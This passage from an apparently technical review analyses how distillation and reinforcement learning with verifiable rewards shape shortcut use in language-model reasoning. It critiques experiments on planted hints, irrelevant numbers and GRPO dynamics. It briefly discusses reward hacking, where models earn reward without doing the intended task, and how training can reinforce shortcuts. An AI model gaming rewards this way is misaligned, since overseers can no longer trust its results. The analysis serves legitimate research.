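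A reasoning trace could itself contain a spurious cue. Long traces often state a candidate answer early, check it and then state it again. If developers have kept only traces with right answers, the candidate will usually be right, so a student model can predict the final answer by repeating the candidate, without learning to use the check. This works in training because the student always sees the teacher's earlier tokens. When the student writes its own trace, the candidate is its own guess, which is wrong more often.

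Only parts of this argument have direct support in language models. Shuieh and colleagues' refusal experiment shows that SFT can teach a pattern at the expense of correct answers, and the addition example shows that a model's description can omit what it did. De Haan and colleagues demonstrated causal confusion, but in agents that weren't language models. The remaining step, that such omissions make a distilled student rely on shortcuts more than its teacher does, is a conjecture.

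### A remedy for traces that don't support their answers

Xie and colleagues designed CoPeD, a training method that aims to make the student's answers depend on its reasoning. Their teacher was GPT-3.5-turbo, and for each problem they obtained two similar traces, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. They then trained the student on two equally weighted tasks. In the first, the student was given the question and had to write the correct trace, the sentence "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the second, it was given the question and the wrong trace, labelled as wrong, and had to write the correct trace.

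The method also gives more weight to some examples than to others. If L_r is the student's loss on the trace and L_a its loss on the answer, the weight falls as

L_r + L_a + |L_r − L_a|

rises. This expression is simply twice the larger of the two losses, so an example counts for little if the student finds either the trace or the answer hard to predict. Xie and colleagues want this to screen out traces that don't lead to their answers. But it could also screen out problems that are merely difficult. And a student that can guess the answer from the question alone will have a low L_a, however little the trace supports the answer, so the weighting could favour some of the examples that it should remove.

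The student models were Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. They were trained on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, and tested on the rest of it and on four other benchmarks. The table gives accuracy for the teacher and Llama2-7B.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | CoPeD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (training tasks) | 42.6% | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| BIG-Bench, other tasks | 44.5% | 29.5% | 39.5% |
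| AGIEval (exam questions) | 50.3% | 24.2% | 31.7% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 92.1% | 61.8% | 71.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 82.2% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Average | 62.3% | 44.3% | 52.9% |

After ordinary distillation, the student beat its teacher by 16 points on the tasks it had practised and did much worse everywhere else. This pattern is consistent with a student that had picked up shortcuts specific to the training tasks, but also with a small model that had learned the tasks properly and knew less science than GPT-3.5.

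CoPeD improved on ordinary distillation on all five benchmarks, including the unfamiliar ones. With Mistral-7B as the student, it raised the average from 53.6% to 61.2%. An earlier method, CasCoD, which trains the reasoning and the answer as two successive steps, reached 61.6%. CoPeD's gains are consistent with the idea that ordinary distillation makes the answer depend too little on the reasoning, but they don't prove it, because practice at correcting mistakes could also improve a student for other reasons.

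### Distilled models and irrelevant numbers

The main evidence for amplification comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained one copy of Qwen2.5-3B by distillation and another by GRPO, using OpenR1-Math-220k, a set of mathematics problems with worked traces. The distilled copy did better on MATH500 but worse on Math500-Noop, the version with irrelevant numbers, so its NoOp gap must have been larger. They conclude that spurious correlations account for much of the gain from distillation.

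The difference between the copies probably comes from the training method. But the comparison shows only that the distilled copy was more sensitive to distractors than the GRPO copy, not that distillation increased that sensitivity. The result would look the same if distillation had left sensitivity unchanged while GRPO lowered it, or if both had lowered it but GRPO had lowered it more. To show that distillation amplified the sensitivity, Fu and colleagues would have to compare the distilled copy with the untrained model or the teacher, and their argument doesn't rely on either comparison.

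The larger gap might also be due to truncation, because Fu and colleagues cut off any response at 24,000 tokens. If the distilled copy had learned to write long traces and spent part of them on the irrelevant numbers, it might sometimes have reached the limit before answering. That would count as an error even if the copy hadn't used an irrelevant number in its calculation.

### Distilled models and planted hints

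The intervention tests do not show amplification. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was built from the same base by ordinary instruction training. For each model, they found a causal chain on three of the six tasks. The next table shows how much the planted hint lowered accuracy (the instruction-to-answer R-ATE) for these two models and for DeepSeek-R1.

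| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19.7% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| MATH500 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| ProofWriter | 0% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| FOLIO | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LogiQA | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Average | 5.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% |

On average, the hint did less than half as much damage to the distilled model as to the instruction-trained one. If distillation generally amplified spurious correlations, we would expect the opposite. But the lower average isn't good evidence that distillation protects a model, because it comes entirely from the addition task. Without it, the averages are 2.4% for the instruction-trained model and 2.6% for the distilled one. The hint's effect was smaller in the distilled model on three tasks and larger on the other three.

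The distilled model was never less sensitive to the hint than DeepSeek-R1. Amplification would produce this kind of difference, but it could also come from size, since DeepSeek-R1 is many times larger. Fu and colleagues also tested the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, while the distilled model learned from an earlier version's traces.

They also report that distillation barely changed the effect of the written steps on the answer, with an average R-ATE of 53.3% compared with 55.9% for the instruction-trained model. However, the six values they list for the distilled model average 68.4%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. If the individual values are right, the distilled model's answers depended more on its written steps than the instruction-trained model's did, especially on LogiQA, where the distilled model's R-ATE was 52.8% and the instruction-trained model's was 6.7%.

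The hint and distractor results can both be correct. A distilled model could follow its reasoning closely, and so resist a hint, but still include irrelevant numbers in that reasoning. The two experiments also used students of very different sizes, and the teacher's derivations are more likely to be too hard for a 3-billion-parameter student than for a 32-billion-parameter one. However, Fu and colleagues found three causal chains in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models too.

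### SFT and DPO in Mistral-7B

Fu and colleagues ran the same tests on three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after SFT and DPO. The SFT and DPO were general instruction-following training, not distillation of long reasoning traces. All three versions saw four worked examples in the prompt because the base model couldn't follow instructions reliably without them.

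| Mistral-7B version | Average effect of steps on answer | Average effect of hint on answer | Causal chains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.9% | 36.9% | 3 of 6 | 31.3% |
| SFT | 32.4% | 39.4% | 0 of 6 | 30.0% |
| DPO | 30.1% | 19.7% | 1 of 6 | 27.5% |

Fu and colleagues read this as SFT strengthening spurious links and DPO weakening them. (Their text gives 13.8% for the effect of the steps after DPO, but the values for the six tasks do average 30.1%.)

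Addition distorts these averages as well. The hint removed 100% of the base model's accuracy on addition, but the effect wasn't statistically significant, so the model must have solved only a handful of the sums without the hint. After DPO, the recorded effect was zero. Without addition, the hint's average effect is 24.3% for the base model, 27.3% after SFT and 23.7% after DPO, so the apparent benefit of DPO over the base model almost disappears.

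The increase after SFT is more widespread. The hint's effect rose on four of the six tasks, including from 6.8% to 57.7% on multiplication and from zero to 22.8% on LogiQA, but fell from 87.8% to 12.0% on ProofWriter. The training may have taught the model to take account of what users say, which is helpful in conversation but harmful when the user suggests a wrong answer. This is an example of SFT adding an unwanted link between the hint and the answer, but it is weak evidence about what a student learns from a reasoning teacher.

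### Students that need the word "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before they check a step or try another approach. The word itself doesn't make the check useful, so in principle a model could check its work without writing the word. Wang and colleagues tested this by making such words almost impossible for models to choose. They chose the words from those that another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, used most often on competition problems.

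Qwen3-32B, which Wang and colleagues class as a model trained by reinforcement learning, changed little in accuracy. It rose from 81.3% to 83.3% on AIME 2024 and fell from 66.7% to 64.4% on the harder AIME 2025. The distilled Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. On AMC 2023, an easier competition, their accuracy fell about as much as that of Qwen3-32B, which dropped from 97.5% to 96.7%.

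Wang and colleagues think that removing these words disrupts the structure that distilled models have copied, so the models no longer check their work properly. This explanation is consistent with training a student to imitate its teacher's text. In that text, a check usually follows "wait", so the student can learn to begin a check when it sees the word without learning when a check is needed. The student's reasoning would then depend on an incidental word.

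The distilled models were all smaller than Qwen3-32B, which might explain the difference, but a result from Phi-4-reasoning-plus counts against this. That model has 14 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning, and banning the words barely changed its accuracy on AIME 2024 (70.0% to 69.3%) and raised it on AIME 2025 (59.3% to 62.7%). It isn't a clean control, though, because it belongs to a different model family and had also learned from a teacher's traces before its reinforcement learning.

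The list of banned words also included "but", "however", "check" and "now", which have many uses besides introducing a check. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a loss of 12 points means three or four more failures per run. Wang and colleagues ran each test five times, which evens out some of the randomness in the models' responses, but every run used the same problems.

### What distillation adds, and what it cannot remove

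Distillation makes small models more accurate, whatever its effect on shortcuts. On the six tasks that Fu and colleagues used, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For many users, that gain will matter more than a slightly greater sensitivity to hints or irrelevant numbers.

Distillation can also teach a student methods it would almost never find by itself. In the two-strategy model, imitation increases p even when p starts close to zero, because the teacher supplies the derivation. But in RLVR, the student has to produce a successful attempt before it can learn from one. A right-or-wrong reward also provides at most one bit of information per attempt, while a trace can show every step of an unfamiliar method.

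Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, examined why RLVR tends to make models more accurate without enabling them to solve new kinds of problems, while distillation can do both. They found that distillation doesn't always add abilities. They conjecture that it does so only when the teacher's traces contain knowledge the student lacks, and that copying a style of reasoning only makes the student more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

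One way to improve distillation is to train the student on traces it writes itself, which is called on-policy distillation. At each point in the student's trace, training moves its probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. This should help with the brake-light problem, because when the student writes a wrong candidate answer, the teacher's probabilities may favour correcting it, which would help the student learn to recover from its own mistakes.

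But on-policy distillation doesn't remove shortcuts that the teacher uses. In the two-strategy model, a common version of the method minimises

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The student again settles at the teacher's share of shortcuts. To get below that share, training needs information that the teacher's probabilities don't contain, such as whether the student's answer was right.

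## How rewarding correct answers acts on a shortcut

Unlike distillation, RLVR trains the model on whether its own answers are right, so it can weaken a shortcut that a teacher would have passed on. How much it weakens the shortcut depends on how often the shortcut gives wrong answers.

### Scoring a group of attempts

GRPO first appeared in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper. Within a group of attempts at the same problem, trace i earns a reward Rᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and its advantage is

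Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of every token in a trace if the trace's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose a group has eight traces. Four work through the genuine derivation, and three of these reach the right answer. The other four take a shortcut, and one of these is right. Half of the answers are right, so the mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one has −1. The averages are

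- Derivation: (3 × 1 − 1 × 1) / 4 = +0.5
- Shortcut: (1 × 1 − 3 × 1) / 4 = −0.5

On balance, training on this group favours the derivation over the shortcut, even though the program checked only the answers. But it strengthens the one shortcut that happened to give the right answer as much as it strengthens each successful derivation, and it weakens the derivation that went wrong. If all eight answers had been right or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

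### The general result

In the two-strategy model, the derivation's share of traces is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With success rates of r_g for the derivation and r_s for the shortcut, the expected reward is

J = p·r_g + (1 − p)·r_s.

Since p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p), the slope of the expected reward is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(r_g − r_s).

Training changes θ, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) of the derivation, in proportion to this slope. In distillation the corresponding term was q − p, which reached zero when the student matched its teacher. Here the slope keeps the same sign throughout training, so the model eventually uses only the strategy with the higher average reward.

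GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of each answer's advantage but not its sign. This gives more weight to rare successes. A single right answer in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 for each right answer when half the group is right.

So RLVR suppresses a shortcut only if the shortcut gets less reward than the derivation on the training problems. For example, using every number in a problem loses no reward if the training problems contain no distractors, so there is no reason on this account to expect RLVR to remove that habit. The rate r_g also depends on how well the model can do the derivation. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found that small models stopped attempting derivations they had rarely completed correctly.

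RLVR strengthens the shortcut if it earns more reward than the derivation. With r_s = 0.9 and r_g = 0.8, the push on the derivation is negative for every p between 0 and 1. At the same success rates, a single round of filtering a teacher's traces raised the shortcut's share from 30% to only 32.5%. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection on the model's new traces, so a small difference in success rates compounds. Thirty rounds of filtering and retraining would raise the shortcut's share from 30% to 94%.

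If the model rarely tries the derivation, the push toward it is tiny. With r_g = 0.8 and r_s = 0.4, the push is 0.1 when p is 0.5 but only 0.004 when p is 0.01, where 92% of groups of eight contain no derivation.

### Two tests of the result

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of rule for right and wrong programs when the checker makes mistakes. The chance that a right program passes the checker replaces r_g, and the chance that a wrong one passes replaces r_s. To test the rule, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupted the checker's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

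| Right programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | Difference | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The change is in the direction the rule predicts, but its size doesn't fit. A difference of −0.1 should have a smaller effect than one of 0.3, yet it destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses may have grown too long and run into the token limit, which would have added further errors to the reward. Accuracy may also be easier to lose than to gain, because there are far more ways to write a wrong program than a right one.

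Kim and colleagues provide evidence about what RLVR does to rare successes. They sampled 256 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, before and after RLVR. Of the problems the model originally solved 65 to 128 times, 83.3% rose above 128 after training. Of those it originally solved one to four times, 61.1% stayed in that range and 16.7% fell to zero.

Even at a success rate of four in 256, about 88% of groups of eight answers would contain no right answer and so have no effect on training. Training on easier problems keeps changing the model, which may make the rare solution even rarer. Kim and colleagues counted right answers rather than derivations, so their result shows that RLVR often fails to reinforce rare successes, whatever strategy produced them.

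### What the two-strategy model leaves out

A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a shortcut that earns reward on one set of problems can spread to another where it fails. A derivation can spread in the same way. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that sharing parameters across prompts both suppresses and amplifies reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task.

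GRPO also has two brakes. Clipping limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Rad and colleagues show that, when the steps are small, clipping doesn't change the main direction of training. The other brake, the KL penalty, has a more lasting effect, because it charges the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. If λ is the weight of the penalty and p₀ the reference model's share of derivations, the best trade-off between expected reward and penalty is at

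log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (r_g − r_s)/λ.

With p₀ = 0.2, r_g − r_s = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the derivation's share rises to 65% and stops. The shortcut survives in the other 35% of traces, although it is right much less often. (This is the result for plain expected reward. GRPO's division by the standard deviation moves the stopping point, but there still is one.)

Real traces also mix strategies. A model might derive most of a solution and guess one step. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so if the answer is right, training strengthens the guess along with the derivation. Training can separate the two only by comparing many traces, some with the guess and some without.

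Finally, a model has more than two options, and this can help a shortcut that earns less than the derivation. Suppose the derivation is always right but makes up only 10% of traces, the shortcut is right 90% of the time and makes up 50%, and the other 40% are hopeless attempts. The average reward is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. If each strategy has its own adjustable number, the push on it is its share times the difference between its success rate and the average:

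- Derivation: 0.1 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.045
- Shortcut: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.55) = 0.175

Training therefore strengthens the shortcut faster than the derivation at first. The derivation starts to catch up only after most of the hopeless attempts have disappeared, and by then it may be so rare that it gains very slowly. If the two were equally accurate, the derivation would never catch up. Rad and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO, in which the most common of several equally rewarded strategies eventually crowds out the others.

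### The argument that RLVR favours correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that rewarding right answers is usually enough to improve the reasoning too. They call a reasoning trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Their proof assumes that correct traces lead to right answers more often than incorrect ones do. They expect this because pretraining gives a model a good grasp of logic. The proof also assumes the group of sampled answers is large and contains both right and wrong ones.

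Let p now be the share of correct traces, α their success rate, β the success rate of incorrect traces, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantages are

- Correct traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- Incorrect traces: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 0.5, α = 0.75, β = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, these are +0.5 and −0.5, the same as in the group of eight. Whenever α is greater than β, training favours correct traces on average.

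The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. The proof does not depend on what makes a trace correct. Wen and colleagues reuse it for long and short traces to explain why models write more as RLVR goes on. If long traces are right more often, training favours length. The same proof would apply to a shortcut that is right more often than the alternatives.

The proof also treats all incorrect traces as one group, which can hide a successful shortcut. Suppose half of the traces are correct derivations that reach the right answer 80% of the time, a quarter use a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, and a quarter are guesses that are right 10% of the time. Then α is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so the assumption holds. But the average reward is 0.65, which puts the shortcut 0.25 above average and the derivations only 0.15 above. Training will strengthen the shortcut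 while weakening incorrect traces as a group by removing the guesses.

Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious correlations weaken. In this example it would rise, because shortcuts would make up a growing share of the incorrect traces. They acknowledge that their assumption can fail, in which case RLVR may reinforce a bias from pretraining that happens to give the right answer. For such cases they suggest additional methods, such as learning from human feedback.

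### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

The proof was partly a response to a puzzle about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. Yue and colleagues had found that RLVR models beat their base models at small K, but the base models catch up and often overtake them at large K. One explanation is that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

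Wen and colleagues think that many of the base model's extra successes are luck. On AIME, which has only 1,000 possible answers, someone who guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. They therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet that standard, the estimate for a problem is

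CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same base model after training with a variant of GRPO. They used a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each trace several times, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The difference was less clear on MATH500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

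When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. Such flaws can persist because GRPO gives every answer in a group zero advantage once all of them are right, so training can no longer favour the ones with correct reasoning.

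These results depend on the judge's accuracy. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested Wen and colleagues' judge on 720 solutions with correct answers. It accepted 90% of the unedited solutions. It accepted 92% after the researchers changed a number in the middle of each solution, and 71% when they instead replaced the final answer with a wrong one. Two larger judges rejected most of the wrong answers but also missed the errors in the middle.

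The judge may catch the lucky guesses that concerned Wen and colleagues more reliably than it catches a single wrong number, because a missing derivation is a more serious fault. The larger judges' verdicts did vary between models. One approved 61.6% of the right-answer solutions from the Qwen2.5 generation and 94.8% of those from newer models. Wen and colleagues' comparison is therefore some evidence that RLVR improved the traces, but it doesn't establish that the traces were valid. CoT-Pass@64 also adds less for newer models, where it differed from Pass@64 by an average of 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for the older generation.

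Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports Wen and colleagues without relying on a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math on its own traces that reached right answers, and its accuracy on new problems rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead trained it on such traces from its RLVR version, accuracy rose to 74.2%, close to the RLVR model's own 74.8%. Both sets of traces had only right answers, so the traces after RLVR must have been better in some way that checking the answer doesn't detect. They might have contained fewer shortcuts, but Kim and colleagues didn't test for that.

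*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which outputs a model produces, but not how it internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' argument, since a model's traces can improve when it produces correct derivations more often, even if it doesn't represent them differently.

### Features that are easy to detect

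Before most of this work on RLVR, Cruz and colleagues directly studied how reinforcement learning affects whether GPT-2 relies on a genuine or a spurious feature. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The model was rewarded for writing positive text if the rating was above 6 and negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

Cruz and colleagues measured how easily GPT-2 could detect each feature by training a small classifier to find it. They then varied the share of training prompts in which the spurious feature appeared without the genuine one. When the genuine feature was very easy to detect, the model needed no such counterexamples. It needed them in 5% of prompts for the rating task and in 50% for a task that involved counting whitespace. Lovering and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning,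 so it isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

The two-strategy model suggests why. Counterexamples lower r_s, but a feature that is hard to detect starts with a small p, which weakens the push from any difference in reward. A difference of about 0.25 at p = 0.01 produces the same push as a difference of 0.01 at p = 0.5.

Counterexamples can also introduce a new shortcut. At 50%, the genuine feature was present in only 25% of the whitespace prompts, so a model that always wrote negative text would be right on the other 75%. GPT-2 seems to have learned this shortcut, since its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features.

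Cruz and colleagues tested one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which training had failed, so their percentages don't carry over to reasoning models. Later work has found related biases in RLVR. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) derives a bias towards simplicity from a mathematical model of reasoning traces and gives theoretical support for some ways to reduce it. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately used the base model's wrong answers as labels. The model received about two and a half times as much reward with these labels as with correct ones. It already tended to give those answers, so it found them easily, and training reinforced its errors.

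## Causal structure before, during and after reinforcement learning

In theory, then, RLVR weakens a shortcut only when the shortcut loses reward. To see what happens in practice, Fu and colleagues classified ten finished models by causal structure, then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and repeated the tests at several points during training.

### Ten finished models

Five ordinary models and five reasoning models each took six tasks, which gives 30 pairs of model and task per group. The ordinary models had a causal chain in 9 pairs (30%) and the reasoning models in 19 (63%). The table shows how many of the six tasks had each kind of edge for each model.

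| Model | Main training | Trace affects answer | Hint affects answer | Causal chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | RLHF | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | RLHF | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama2-70B | RLHF | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama2-7B | RLHF | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction training | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
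| DeepSeek-R1 | Distillation and RLVR | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The two groups differ in more than their training method. Four of the five ordinary models came out in 2023 or earlier, and those four were tested on GSM8K, while the others were tested on MATH500. The fifth, the more recent Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had as many causal chains as each distilled model, so much of the difference between 30% and 63% may come from the age of the models. Size is a less likely explanation. Bao and colleagues concluded that making a model larger doesn't by itself strengthen its causal structure, although Llama2-70B has two causal chains here and Llama2-7B has none.

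DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had causal chains on 83% of their tasks, compared with 50% for each distilled model. The difference is mostly in how they respond to the hint, which had a significant effect in 1 of their 12 pairs and in 9 of the distilled models' 18. The closest comparison is between QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which share a base model. But their developers trained them on different data. Also, two of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's three hint edges come from losses of only 2.3% and 2.6%.

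A difference of two causal chains is also small for this measure. Fu and colleagues found 2, 3, 2 and 3 causal chains when they put zero, two, four and eight worked examples, respectively, in GPT-3.5's prompt, without any further training. Models with the same number of causal chains can also behave differently. For example, random thinking significantly lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy on four tasks but DeepSeek-R1's on none.

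### GRPO on an instruction-tuned model

The training runs are better evidence because they compare a model with earlier versions of itself. In one run, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 2,000 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems similar to those in MATH500. Because the model is small, they tested it on six-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, which are easier than the arithmetic they gave the larger models. Its average accuracy on the six tasks rose from 0.59 to 0.62, and the number of causal chains rose from one to four.

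| Task | Effect of steps, before | After | Effect of hint, before | After | Causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% | 93.8% | 7.2% | 20.4% | Neither |
| Multiplication | 72.3% | 72.4% | 6.3% | 9.0% | Neither |
| MATH500 | 90.2% | 72.9% | 13.1% | 0% | After only |
| ProofWriter | 49.9% | 39.2% | 11.2% | 1.5% | After only |
| FOLIO | 58.1% | 46.0% | 3.8% | 0% | Both |
| LogiQA | 27.3% | 27.7% | 3.1% | 1.9% | After only |
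| Average | 61.2% | 58.7% | 7.5% | 5.5% | |

All three new causal chains appeared because the hint no longer had a significant effect. The steps already had a significant effect on every task before training, and their average effect fell slightly after it. Excluding addition, the average fell from 59.6% to 51.6%. Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR both reduces spurious correlations and strengthens genuine causal links, but this run supports only the claim about spurious correlations. The weaker effect isn't necessarily bad, because a model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at recovering from random steps.

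The hint's effect fell on four tasks and rose on two. On the three logic tasks it fell from an average of 6.0% to 1.1%, even though the training problems were all mathematical. Fu and colleagues call this compelling evidence that RLVR teaches "transferable causal patterns". But on the two arithmetic tasks, which are much closer to the training problems, the effect rose from 6.8% to 14.7%. If the model had learned to ignore irrelevant suggestions in general, we would expect it to ignore them in addition problems too.

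Some labels also changed because of small differences in the results. If the model got about 60% of the 600 LogiQA questions right, the fall from 3.1% to 1.9% that changed LogiQA's label to a causal chain amounts to about four questions. FOLIO was labeled a causal chain from the start, even though the hint made the model lose 3.8% of its accuracy, because a loss of that size isn't significant on only 204 problems.

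The NoOp gap fell from 39% to about 17% after training, so irrelevant numbers hurt performance much less. This result is harder to dismiss because the fall is far larger than sampling noise would normally produce with 500 problems.

The reason for the improvement is less clear, because the DeepScaleR problems probably gave the model no extra reward for ignoring stray numbers or planted hints. The improvement may be a side effect of another change, such as using derivations more often. Fu and colleagues also had no control for this run, such as a second copy trained on the same problems without rewarding right answers, for example by SFT on a random selection of its own attempts. Such a control would have shown whether the reward caused the improvement or whether more practice at mathematics was enough.

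### What happened between the start and the end

Fu and colleagues also trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which had no instruction training, on the same problems. The next table shows both runs, with averages calculated from the values they list for the six tasks.

| Starting model and step | Causal chains | Average effect of steps | Average effect of hint | Effect of hint on addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
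| Instruct, 0 | 1 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Instruct, 200 | 2 | 53.0% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Instruct, 1,000 | 3 | 63.1% | 12.8% | 58.1% |
| Instruct, 2,000 | 4 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 20.4% |
| Base, 0 | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 94.9% |
| Base, 600 | 1 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 44.0% |
| Base, 1,000 | 0 | 62.8% | 11.1% | 17.8% |
| Base, 2,000 | 2 | 64.9% | 15.4% | 59.4% |

Progress in the Instruct run was less steady than the count of causal chains suggests. The count rose by one at every checkpoint, but the average effect of the hint also rose from 7.7% to 12.8% between steps 200 and 1,000. The count does not reflect this increase because it was mostly on addition, where the hint already had a significant effect.

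In the base run, the count of causal chains (0, 1, 0 and 2) understates how much RLVR changed the model. The effects changed much more than in the Instruct run, with the average effect of the hint falling from 56.0% to 15.4%. It was lowest at step 1,000, when the model had no causal chains. The one chain it had at step 600, on FOLIO, had disappeared because the hint's effect on that task rose from 1.8% to 10.7%.

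This is the paper's best support for the claim that RLVR makes models less sensitive to irrelevant content. However, most of the change came in the first 600 training steps, and part of it may be the base model learning to answer questions at all. The reasoning steps also gained influence mainly in arithmetic. Their effect rose from 5.1% to 97.8% on addition and from 48.0% to 80.4% on multiplication, while the average for the other four tasks rose only from 48.5% to 52.8%.

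Fu and colleagues write that RLVR "consistently improves the causal relationships" during training. But in both runs, the hint's effect on addition more than tripled between two checkpoints. There is only one run from each starting model, so it is impossible to tell how much of this change would recur in another run.

### A correlation from eight points

If RLVR improves causal structure by reducing reliance on spurious features, the number of causal chains should rise as the NoOp gap falls. To test this, Fu and colleagues pooled the checkpoints from both runs and calculated how much each measure had changed since the start of the checkpoint's run. The two changes were correlated at r = −0.68 (p = 0.065), which Fu and colleagues describe as robust evidence of a tight link.

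The p-value for a correlation depends on the number of points n, through

t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²)).

With n = 8, the t-statistic is −0.68 × √(6/0.5376) = −2.27, which gives p = 0.064 and matches the reported value within rounding. Seven points would give p = 0.09 and nine would give p = 0.04, so the correlation almost certainly uses eight points, all four checkpoints from each run.

Two of those eight points are the starting models, whose change is zero on both measures by definition. They contain no information about whether the two measures move together, but they can still create a correlation. Suppose the gap had fallen by the same amount at each of the six later checkpoints, however many causal chains the model had gained. The gains were 1, 0 and 2 in the base run and 1, 2 and 3 in the Instruct run. Those six points would show no relationship, but adding the two points at zero would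 produce a correlation of −0.62.

The actual gaps varied, and Fu and colleagues report that in the base run the gap and the count moved in opposite directions. But the reported correlation of −0.68 is only slightly stronger than the −0.62 that the two starting points alone could produce. With six data points, a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.81 to reach the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

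Training time could also be a common cause, since 2,000 steps might make a model better at ignoring both hints and stray numbers without either improvement affecting the other.

### RLVR on a distilled model

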